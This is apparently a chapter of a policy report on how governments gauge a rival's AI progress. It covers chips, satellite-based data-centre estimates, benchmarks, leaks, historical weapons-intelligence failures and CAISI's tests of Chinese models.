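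A count of the chips inside China also misses chips that Chinese companies use abroad. Renting chips in foreign data centres over the internet is generally legal, and Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Even an American address does not show who controls a chip. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reports that both buyers are Chinese-owned.

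A laboratory that trains on Chinese chips may get less out of each chip than its specifications suggest. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for these chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented.

### Data centres seen from above

Satellite images can show whether a data centre is running, which sales records cannot. Modern AI chips give off so much heat that most large sites have rows of cooling units outside or on the roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database explains how analysts count the units and their fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and infer how much power the computers can draw. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

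Epoch expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But its analysts once mistook the air-cooled condensers on a building at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts. They rechecked because that was far too much for a building of that size, and might not have noticed an error of 30 per cent.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is a good example of the whole calculation. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, and the site's entry in the database, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, give these steps:

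| Step | Result | Where error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the cooling equipment on four buildings | Enough for 286 megawatts of computers | The type and capacity of the equipment |
| Allow for empty racks | About 216 megawatts | The occupancy rate, about 76 per cent, is for the wider district |
| Leave out a building that is not yet running | 170 megawatts | Judging activity from photographs |
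| Infer the chips from estimates of Huawei's sales | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B chips | The photographs do not show which chips are inside |
| Convert to a common unit | 81,000 H100-equivalents | Specifications may overstate useful work |

The signs that a building was running included water vapour above a cooling tower, parked cars, and coloured ghost images produced by turning fans. The 90 per cent range for the final figure is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. As a check, Cottier and Bye calculate that Horinger would have used 11 per cent of the estimated total sales of 910C chips, which they consider plausible. However, they also used the sales estimates to decide which chips were in the buildings, so an error in those estimates could affect both the result and the check.

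Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 per cent of the compute of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That estimate is uncertain, but even at the top of Epoch's range, Horinger would have only about 12 per cent.

The uncertainty grows when an analyst estimates what model the site could train. If, for illustration, the three running buildings spent 90 days on one model at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, they would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, or between 2.2 and 8.7 × 10²⁶ across Epoch's range. If only a quarter of the chips worked on the model, and for only 60 days, the lower figure would drop to about 3.7 × 10²⁵, less than a twentieth of the upper one. An analyst cannot tell from a photograph how many chips are training a model or for how long, since developers may also use the data centres that Epoch AI tracks to run experiments and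 serve customers.

Estimates for whole countries have larger gaps. Epoch's database covers about 46 per cent of the world's AI compute (range 30 to 79 per cent) and is most likely to miss small or obscure sites. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, found that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their own building-by-building count, which their company SemiAnalysis sells, is more than 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States, but these totals measure data-centre capacity rather than the number of AI chips.

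Analysts may also know a site's size without knowing who uses it. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a Chinese site with about 123,000 H100-equivalents, whose chips ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses. Whether it does would greatly affect an estimate of ByteDance's next model. Estimates go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a year-old figure for the largest site would be less than a third of the current one.

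### Papers and staff

Publications show which problems a laboratory is working on and sometimes how it solves them. But they appear months after the work, and companies choose what to publish. A stop in publication can also be a sign of secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Such silence is weaker evidence about AI, because companies routinely withhold their methods for commercial reasons.

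Records of researchers' careers can help analysts estimate how much talent a country has. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that an American intelligence body keep lists of the most important Chinese AI researchers and organisations. She also cites public work by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which has measured China's contribution to influential AI research and studied how many Chinese science graduates stay in the United States.

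Staffing figures are less useful for judging a single laboratory. DeepSeek has a relatively small staff, and its researchers reportedly spend at least half their time on projects they choose themselves. An analyst counting its employees would not have predicted its success. A burst of hiring also does not show that a project is going well, since a laboratory may recruit specialists because it is stuck.

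### Tests of released models

Once a rival releases a model, analysts can test its ability directly. The usual tools are benchmarks, standard sets of problems with a scoring rule. No single benchmark covers everything, so Epoch combines many of them in its Capabilities Index. The index gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. It predicts the model's score on the benchmark as

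score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

and Epoch chooses the values that best fit the actual results. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests.

The index is useful for following overall progress, but it doesn't show a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Epoch AI's newsletter (November 2025) discussed a "Claudiness" factor in benchmark scores. Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better on long tasks with computer tools, and worse on mathematics and images, than other models with similar overall scores. A military planner worried about hacking would want to know about such differences but could easily miss them by looking only at the index.

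The index also depends on the quality of its benchmarks. Epoch found that OSWorld, a popular test of whether models can operate a computer, relies on simple tasks and often depends on how a model interprets ambiguous instructions. Developers may also train their models on problems much like those in well-known tests, which raises the models' scores faster than their ability to do unfamiliar work.

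Open-weight models can reveal something about the chips behind them. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found "fingerprints" of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese models. These fingerprints connect particular models to hardware that their developers might prefer not to discuss, but they do not show how many of the chips the developers had.

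Analysts can look at the same released models and disagree about who is ahead and by how much. When the Chinese model GLM-5.2 appeared to match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at working as an agent, Axios found estimates of the American lead that ranged from almost nothing to nine months. Some sceptics thought test scores mattered less than China's shortage of chips. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, suggested the opposite, that China might have much better models in private, which tests of released models cannot rule out.

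A strong release can also look like a sudden leap even when it fits an existing trend. DeepSeek's R1 caused a panic in January 2025, but Hastings-Woodhouse cites later analysis suggesting that observers could have predicted its performance by extending the known relationship between compute and ability. The release should have changed their view of DeepSeek more than their view of how fast AI was improving.

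### Reports from inside

Someone inside a laboratory may know things that no photograph or public test could reveal. In July 2026, a document "claiming to be the transcript" of a four-hour meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors spread on the Chinese internet, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that, according to the leaked minutes, Liang said Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to larger companies. He added that DeepSeek needed them less because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He also expected the United States to keep its lead for now.

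Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, wrote that Bloomberg had not verified the document. But people familiar with the matter told them that DeepSeek had suspended a new funding round partly because the online reports frustrated Liang. This makes the document more likely to be genuine, although an inaccurate version of his remarks might have annoyed him just as much.

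Analysts can also check a leak's claims against other evidence. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* compared the main technical claims with public disclosures, technical papers and supply-chain data. This can expose impossible claims, though plausible ones may still be false.

Even an accurate transcript would record only what Liang wanted investors to believe. He was asking them for money, so he had reason to sound confident about DeepSeek's plans and to explain its need for more compute. The leaker may also have had a motive. ChinaTalk asks who in the audience had reasons to "poke holes in Liang's vision". In other cases, a laboratory or its government might plant a document.

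An intercepted message between two engineers avoids some of the problems of material written for outsiders. But engineers may exaggerate to each other, and they leave out what they both already know. "It passed" is of little use to a spy who does not know which test the model took, how many attempts it had, or what help it received.

### Why full access still leaves doubt

Even a spy with full access would have to interpret the test results, because a score can depend on the setup, the software that presents the problem, carries out the model's actions and may help it keep track of earlier attempts. ARC-AGI-3, for example, tests whether a model can work out how to succeed in unfamiliar, game-like environments. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on it with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. With the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3 per cent.

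A spy who saw only the higher score would report that OpenAI had completely solved the test, while one who saw only the lower score might report that OpenAI was behind Anthropic, whose Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup. Both scores are correct, but the standard setup is better for comparing models under similar conditions, and the adapted one is closer to what a determined owner can get from its own model. A government preparing to face a rival's AI should usually care more about the adapted score, because the rival will use the best setup it can build.

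How Astra compares with Fable also depends on the kind of test. They roughly tied on Epoch's Capabilities Index. But when Epoch tried them on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand, Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points behind Fable. None of the six models in that trial met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. These tasks are probably a better guide than the index to whether a rival's AI can speed up research. But they come from one organisation, and results might differ in a chip factory or a weapons laboratory.

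How a government words its question therefore matters. People with the same documents could argue for years over "Has the rival reached human-level AI?", but someone with access could answer "Can its model, with the best setup its engineers have built, find a serious flaw in this software within a day?"

### Combining the evidence: an illustrative calculation

Evidence about a rival's AI programme, such as whether it has crossed a well-defined threshold, is usually more useful in combination, if analysts allow for how reliable each piece is.

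The government initially believes there is a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that the rival has crossed the threshold. Satellite images then show a large increase in power use at the rival's main data centre. The government judges that this is twice as likely if the rival has crossed the threshold than if it has not. This doubles the odds to 2 to 4, or a 33 per cent chance.

Next, a source supplies a leaked test result showing that the rival's model passed. The government thinks it would receive such a report 80 per cent of the time if the rival had crossed the threshold and 10 per cent of the time if not. The report is therefore eight times as likely if the rival has crossed it, which raises the odds that it has from 1:2 to 4:1, a probability of 80 per cent.

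But suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the source is worthless and would produce such a report half the time whatever the truth. The chance of receiving the report is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 71 per cent, if the rival has crossed the threshold, and 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 22 per cent, if it has not. The report is now only about 3.2 times as likely in the first case, so the government's belief should rise to about 62 per cent instead of 80.

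A better test would not fully solve this problem. Even if the test were perfect, passing every system above the threshold and none below it, the same doubts about the source would hold the government's belief that the rival had crossed the threshold to about 74 per cent. Keeping the original, imperfect test but adding a second, equally doubtful source that also reported a pass would instead raise that belief to about 84 per cent. The government would therefore gain more from another source than from a perfect test.

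That works only if the second source's errors are independent of the first's. Two employees who heard the same rumour provide little more evidence than one. If the first source had seen news of the data centre's growing power use and guessed that the model must have passed, the leak would add nothing to the satellite images, and the government's belief should stay at 33 per cent.

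## How accurate past estimates of rivals' weapons were

To judge how far to trust a leak or a satellite image, a government needs to know how often such evidence has misled it in the past. There is little record of this for AI, because outsiders seldom find out how good a rival's unreleased models were. The record for weapons is much longer, since governments secretly estimated their rivals' progress, and occupying armies, defectors and opened archives later revealed what the rivals had built.

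### The German atomic bomb

German chemists split the uranium atom in 1938, and many physicists in America feared that Germany was up to two years ahead in developing a bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014), they assumed, unless they knew otherwise, that the best German scientists were working on one with all of German industry behind them. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". But as Wellerstein points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015), Compton had seen no intelligence about Germany. He was reasoning from American progress, and his conclusion supported the faster American programme he wanted.

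That same month, German leaders decided against an all-out effort to build a bomb. Their armaments minister and physicists thought it would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, according to *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). Germany kept only a modest research programme, mainly on reactors.

By the end of 1943 British intelligence, which had a spy at a German scientific publisher, had concluded that Germany's nuclear programme was making no real progress. Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, was too easy to track for someone building a secret bomb, and there was no sign of the factories a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that he could not accept this as final while there were "definite possibilities" that it was wrong. He had a point, since failing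 to find a bomb project did not prove there wasn't one. But Wellerstein adds that the uncertainty was convenient for Groves, because the danger of a German bomb could justify nearly anything.

The Manhattan Project was so secret that nobody could tell ordinary intelligence officers about atomic energy, so they would not have known what to look for. In late 1943 the army set up a special mission called Alsos, whose scientists followed the Allied armies through Europe. Italian physicists told them that a German bomb would take at least a decade, and a French physicist in Paris said the Germans had made little progress. In November 1944 the mission reached Strasbourg and found documents showing that Germany had no bomb and was far behind even on reactors. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, later called this evidence "irrefutable", according to the US Army's *Alsos Mission seizes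 French government arsenal, September 1944*. At the time he still wanted confirmation, and Groves was not fully convinced until the spring of 1945, when the Allies captured the German scientists and about 1,100 tons of uranium ore.

The mission found the Strasbourg documents eight months before the first American test. The Manhattan Project continued, and Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist who left its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos once it was clear that there was no race with Germany.

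### The first Soviet atomic bomb

The Americans made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union, underestimating how soon it would have a bomb. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, as the war ended US intelligence agencies thought the most likely date was 1953, Groves predicted it would take 20 years, and President Truman thought the Soviet Union would "never" manage it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, with help from stolen American designs.

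American forecasters had missed the date, but the US Air Force soon detected the explosion. On 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. Laboratories established that the dust came from an atomic explosion, and Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September. Three days before the announcement, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Its writers had presumably not heard about the dust. The correction was a major reason Truman ordered work to continue on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, in January 1950.

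In *The Nuclear Spies*, the historian Vince Houghton compares American intelligence on the German and Soviet nuclear programmes. According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, Houghton argues that the Americans did well against Germany because Groves controlled the whole effort, while the later effort against the Soviet Union was less centralised. This is probably only part of the explanation, because Alsos could also read German files after Allied armies overran the laboratories, and nobody had that kind of access in the Soviet Union.

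### The missile gap

In the mid-1950s American agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range bombers. *Are you really in a race?* reports that it had only 30 of its M-4 bombers in 1956, while the United States had built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American officials began to fear a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would soon have enough ICBMs to destroy American bombers on the ground.

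The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this fear. In February 1959 he announced that his country had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. By June CIA analysts had accepted this as fact, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), the agency's own history of the episode.

Other evidence did not fit. A panel of outside experts had expected the Soviet Union to make 30 to 40 test flights by the summer of 1959, but it made only 25. In the spring of 1960 a working group examined about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed only the test range and rated none of the others as probable. CIA analysts estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, who would be hard to hide. The Air Force answered that American intelligence was missing the evidence. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part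 of the Soviet Union, and the flights ended on 1 May 1960, when Soviet forces shot one down on its way to photograph suspected sites.

The estimates therefore got worse before they got better. In August 1960 the Air Force forecast 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, while the Army and Navy forecast 200, and the agencies added 36 dissenting footnotes to their joint estimate. The table compares the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had with other forecasts from Parkinson and Potter and from the September 1961 estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, published by the US State Department.

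| Estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | In mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960, joint estimate | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| June 1961, joint estimate | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | "a few" | 100–200 |
| June 1961, Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
| September 1961, joint estimate | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
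| Actual number | 4 in mid-1961 | 91 |

Several kinds of evidence corrected the mistake. In August 1960 an American Corona satellite returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space. In October a new type of missile exploded at the Soviet test range, killing the commander of the country's missile forces, and analysts gradually worked out that the Soviet Union was developing a replacement for its first ICBM. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev had almost no ICBMs. Better satellite photographs that summer showed few launch sites under construction. Penkovsky could have been mistaken or lying, and the satellites could have missed sites, but both were unlikely to be wrong in the same direction.

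The first Soviet ICBM was huge, and its fuel had to stay so cold that crews could not keep the missile ready for long. Soviet leaders chose to build only a few launchers and wait for a better model. American analysts had seen continued testing of the first ICBM and assumed that large numbers would follow. Cabell (1961) noted in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor, September 61*, written for the president, that the Soviet Union could have deployed considerably more, so the analysts had judged Soviet capability correctly but misjudged Soviet plans.

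Daniel Ellsberg, who was a RAND analyst in 1961, later recalled that an estimate that year gave a figure of exactly four Soviet ICBMs, against about forty American ones. The ratio is right, but the declassified September estimate gives 10 to 25 launchers, and the figure of four comes from later analysis. The agencies' new forecast for mid-1963 was correct. They could see which sites were under construction and knew that each would take about 18 months or more to finish.

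### Soviet biological weapons and Iraq's missing ones

The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a military accident, but had little idea of the programme's size until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described a network of supposedly civilian laboratories working on weapons. British and American leaders then pressed Moscow in private, and in 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to stop.

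The Soviet Union had misjudged the United States too. President Nixon publicly ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but Soviet officials assumed that the Americans would cheat, and they cheated partly for that reason.

In October 2002 American agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, American inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. An important piece of evidence had been a purchase of aluminium tubes, which the CIA believed were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The US Energy Department, which had the government's best centrifuge experts, correctly thought they were for ordinary rockets. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* notes that Saddam Hussein had also made the truth harder to see, probably by keeping his weapons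 programmes ambiguous to deter Iran. President Bush later called going to war on faulty intelligence the biggest regret of his presidency, according to Koch's *Weapons grade*.

### How often the estimates were right

These cases are famous partly because many of the estimates were wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often estimates fail. Several researchers have tried to count the failures, and their results differ widely.

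The political scientist Alexander Montgomery studied American estimates of 16 countries thought to have sought nuclear weapons, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. Koch reports that the United States overestimated nine of them. Montgomery later published the research with Adam Mount as "Misestimation". An early version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), attributes the errors mostly to existing policy and less to culture and bureaucracy. North Korea was one of Montgomery's examples. American warnings that it was enriching uranium had grown louder as relations worsened, and in 2010 Montgomery considered them dubious. But that November North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a modern enrichment plant, so a count of errors can become outdated as new evidence appears.

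Alex Bollfrass, who searched government archives for Cold War estimates, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Bollfrass reported in Good Authority that American and British estimates of nuclear programmes were right well over 90 per cent of the time, and that since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. Continental European agencies were wrong half the time.

The two researchers were partly counting different things. Montgomery judged each country's case as a whole and included only countries suspected of seeking a bomb, while Bollfrass scored individual estimates. If an agency wrote nine accurate reports on a country and one alarming one that shaped policy, Montgomery might count an overestimate where Bollfrass would count 90 per cent accuracy. Bollfrass's figure is more useful to a government deciding whether to believe a single report, and Montgomery's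 is more useful to one worried about being badly wrong on its main rival.

Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, scored nearly 200 American assessments of whether foreign countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons, and found almost 80 per cent correct. Accuracy rose from 49 per cent in 1957–58 to 87 per cent in 1960–66, calculated from figures in the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*. When analysts were certain that a country would seek the bomb, they were right 6 times out of 14 in the earlier period and 29 times out of 31 in the later one. Miller attributes the improvement to analysts learning from their early failures. Better satellites are an unlikely cause, because many of the gains were in estimates of allies, such as West Germany, that the Corona satellites were not watching for this purpose. These assessments were about intentions, so they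 are weaker evidence of how well analysts could judge a programme's progress.

Even a useful estimate can express too much certainty. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) tested about 2,000 national security officials and found them "overwhelmingly overconfident". Leaders told that something is 90 per cent likely should probably assume a lower figure unless they know the analyst's record.

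### Why analysts erred, and whether AI analysts would

Many overestimates came from deliberate caution. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* explains that analysts leaned towards the most plausible worst case because they thought an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean spending too much on defence. They rarely considered that Soviet weapons programmes were partly a reaction to American ones, so the extra spending could increase the threat. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* found that agencies did not usually exaggerate nuclear programmes unless they expected an arms race. American and Chinese analysts both expect one in AI, so they are likely to overestimate each other's progress.

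Agencies also had money at stake. The Air Force, whose bombers and missiles would counter a Soviet missile force, gave the highest estimates. The Army and Navy gave the lowest and came closest to the truth, but they had interests too, since a large Soviet force would have strengthened the Air Force's claim on the defence budget. Parkinson and Potter observe that the dissenting footnotes of 1960 supported the short-term interests of the individual services. The accuracy of the Army and Navy estimates does not show that they had better methods. AI companies have comparable interests. A company seeking public money or lighter rules benefits if officials believe a foreign rival is close behind, while one defending its share price may prefer investors to believe its lead is safe.

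Khrushchev's deception worked because Soviet propaganda pointed to real achievements in space, and Americans inferred a large missile force from them. An AI laboratory could publish one spectacular mathematical proof and let foreigners assume that its model was equally good at hacking. The AI expert Missy Cummings has argued that AI advances are relatively easy to fake and that rivals may then spend heavily trying to match them, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Public releases have made such a bluff harder because anyone can test a released model, which Americans could not do with Soviet missiles, but claims about unreleased models are still as hard to check as Khrushchev's were.

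A shortage of experts was another cause. War on the Rocks quotes Goudsmit's remark that "a Mata Hari with a Ph.D. in physics is rare". Spies who could explain why a training run succeeded are also rare. Analysts also need to understand their own side's programme. The CIA could work out how many builders 500 Soviet missiles would need only because American contractors had told it how they built theirs. An intelligence service that doesn't know what its own country's laboratories have achieved internally lacks that basis for comparison.

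AI differs most from these weapons in the evidence available to settle disputes about a rival's progress. An atomic test scatters dust that foreign aircraft can collect and a suitably equipped laboratory can identify. A model may cross an important threshold during an ordinary test inside a company, leaving nothing for outsiders to collect. Even its developers may not notice at once, because new abilities can surprise them, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out. Biological weapons are a closer comparison than nuclear ones, because a biological weapons laboratory looked like a civilian one from outside, just as a data centre training a dangerous model looks like one serving customers.

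Data centres are AI's closest equivalent to missile launch sites, since both take many months to build and satellites can photograph both. But unlike a launcher, which fires one missile at a time, the same data centre can produce a much better model next year than this year.

Another difficulty is how long corrections can take. The joint missile estimate of February 1960 was not corrected until September 1961, nineteen months later. A four-month lead, like the one the best closed AI models hold over open-weight ones, could disappear long before such a correction.

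Speed also makes sudden jumps more important. CIA's *Limits of Prediction* explains that analysts are very good at extending trends, and their frequent success makes them too confident when a trend is about to break. The CIA correctly predicted for decades where North Korea's nuclear programme was heading, but failed to predict its rapid advances over several months in 2017, according to WRAL's *U.S. Intelligence Failed to Foresee North Korea's Nuclear Strides*. An analyst tracking a rival's AI might likewise predict the next two years fairly well but be badly wrong about the next few months.

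One advantage of fast progress is that analysts can make many forecasts and see the results quickly, which helps if Miller is right that they improve by learning from mistakes. An intelligence service could predict how each new foreign model will perform, test it on release, and have a dozen scored forecasts within a year or two. This would be valuable practice, but a good record on released models would not prove that the service's estimates of unreleased ones were any better.

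### Whether better intelligence would have calmed the races

The Bulletin article and *Are you really in a race?* both argue that the United States twice rushed to develop a weapon when its opponent was not doing the same. If American leaders had known in 1942 that Germany had no serious bomb project, they might have spent less on their own, which took 0.4 per cent of the country's economic output in 1944. If they had known in 1958 how few missiles the Soviet Union would build, they might have introduced ICBMs more slowly. *Are you really in a race?* suggests that the two efforts brought forward atomic bombs by perhaps a decade and ICBMs by about five years, but these are guesses about what would otherwise have happened. Some participants agreed that knowing more would have changed their behaviour. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology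 Races*, quote Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to support atomic research, as saying that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

However, American leaders did not slow work on the bomb once they knew they were no longer in a race with Germany. In February 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. By June, more than a year before the first American test, he was describing the race in the past tense. By then the bomb's purpose was shifting from deterring Germany to attacking Japan. Alsos also took on a new purpose, keeping German scientists and materials away from the Soviet Union. In March 1945, at Groves's request, 612 American bombers destroyed a nuclear plant near Berlin that lay in the planned Soviet zone.

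After the missile gap closed, the United States kept building ICBMs and had deployed 1,054 by 1967. It had some reason to continue, because the September 1961 estimate predicted that the Soviet force would grow. The Soviet force did grow, to between 205 and 235 launchers by mid-1964, according to a later estimate published by the US State Department. In a speech in October 1961, American officials had also told the Soviet Union that they knew how weak it was. *Are you really in a race?* argues that the speech humiliated Khrushchev and may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later.

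Accurate intelligence can also fail to reassure people who do not believe it. In January 1960 the new defence secretary said there was no missile gap, and the head of the CIA told senators that the Soviet programme was not a crash effort. The senators suspected that the administration had only changed how it measured the threat. Their suspicion was understandable, because the agencies had no photographs of the missing missile sites and their forecast was still far too high. Soviet officials had even less reason to doubt Nixon's announcement about biological weapons, which was true, but they doubted it too.

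The case for better intelligence is therefore strongest early in a race, before a government has spent its money and found other uses for the weapon. In the summer of 1942, reliable news of Germany's decision might have kept the Manhattan Project smaller, although Groves and Compton would have worried that Germany could change its mind. By November 1944, the factories were already making uranium and plutonium for the bomb.

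## What governments are known to be doing to gauge foreign AI

The American government publishes its orders to assess foreign AI and some of the results, while China's government publishes very little of either. Neither government discloses what its spies have learned about the other's laboratories. The public record is therefore best on American tests of Chinese models that anyone can download and worst on unreleased models, where a good estimate would be most useful.

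### American orders and the official assessment

In America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the White House told intelligence agencies to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. It gave a more public job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST, CAISI must test Chinese frontier models and publish the results. It must also assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems and the state of international competition in AI.

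These orders show what the government wants to know, but not whether it has found out. In October 2026 President Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence. The choice of leader does not show that the group's task is to estimate foreign AI capabilities, though an intelligence chief would be a sensible person to oversee that work.

The American intelligence agencies' main public product is the Annual Threat Assessment, which the law requires. In the March 2026 edition, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, or ODNI (2026), called China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and wrote that it aims to replace the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030. ODNI also wrote that China was spreading the use of AI at home and abroad, helped by a large pool of talent, extensive data and government money. China's government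 announced its 2030 goal in 2017, so American agencies could learn of it without spying.

ODNI did not estimate how far behind China was in AI, although it gave figures on other difficult subjects. It put al-Qaeda's membership at between 15,000 and 28,000, and forecast that the number of missiles threatening the United States would rise from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. It also wrote that no country had yet built a quantum computer able to break current encryption, but its section on AI contains no comparable statement about what China's best systems can or cannot do. ODNI may well have put one only in the classified version, since publishing it would help China work out how much American agencies know.

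The 2026 edition of the US intelligence community's Annual Threat Assessment treats AI far more prominently than the 2024 and 2025 editions, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). But the 2025 edition already described China's strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030, so the public judgement of China's position barely changed during a year in which its models improved a great deal. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, gave China's AI one sentence when she presented the assessment to senators (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*).

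### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI publishes much more detail, because it tests models that Chinese companies have released. Its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models found that they lagged behind the best American ones. In November 2025 it tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though still behind the leading American models.

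In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) reported that it was the best Chinese model the centre had evaluated and that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. These are the scores, in per cent except for the last row:

| Test | Subject | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | OpenAI GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
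| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
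| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Overall rating | All of the above | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The apparent gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. GPT-5.5 beat V4 by an average of about 3 percentage points on the five science and mathematics tests, but by about 35 points on hacking, PortBench and the abstract puzzles. Some of the mathematics tests are now too easy to separate the best models. The hacking score matters far more than the mathematics scores to a government worried about cyberattacks, though CAISI estimated V4's hacking score from only some of the challenges.

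DeepSeek's own results suggested a much smaller gap, with V4 about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found that V4 performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The results disagree mainly because they come from different tests. DeepSeek chose which ones to report, while CAISI fixed its list before it saw the scores. CAISI also used two tests whose problems are not public, so DeepSeek could not easily have trained V4 on them. To check that it was running the model properly, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond.

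CAISI's estimate is the more believable of the two, but it has weaknesses. Outsiders cannot check results on PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published. On the software and hacking tasks, CAISI used a standard setup and limited how much text each model could process, so its scores may understate what V4's owner can get from the model. NIST describes CAISI as a key part of its efforts to advance American leadership in AI, so CAISI is not a neutral judge, even if its methods leave less room for bias than DeepSeek's.

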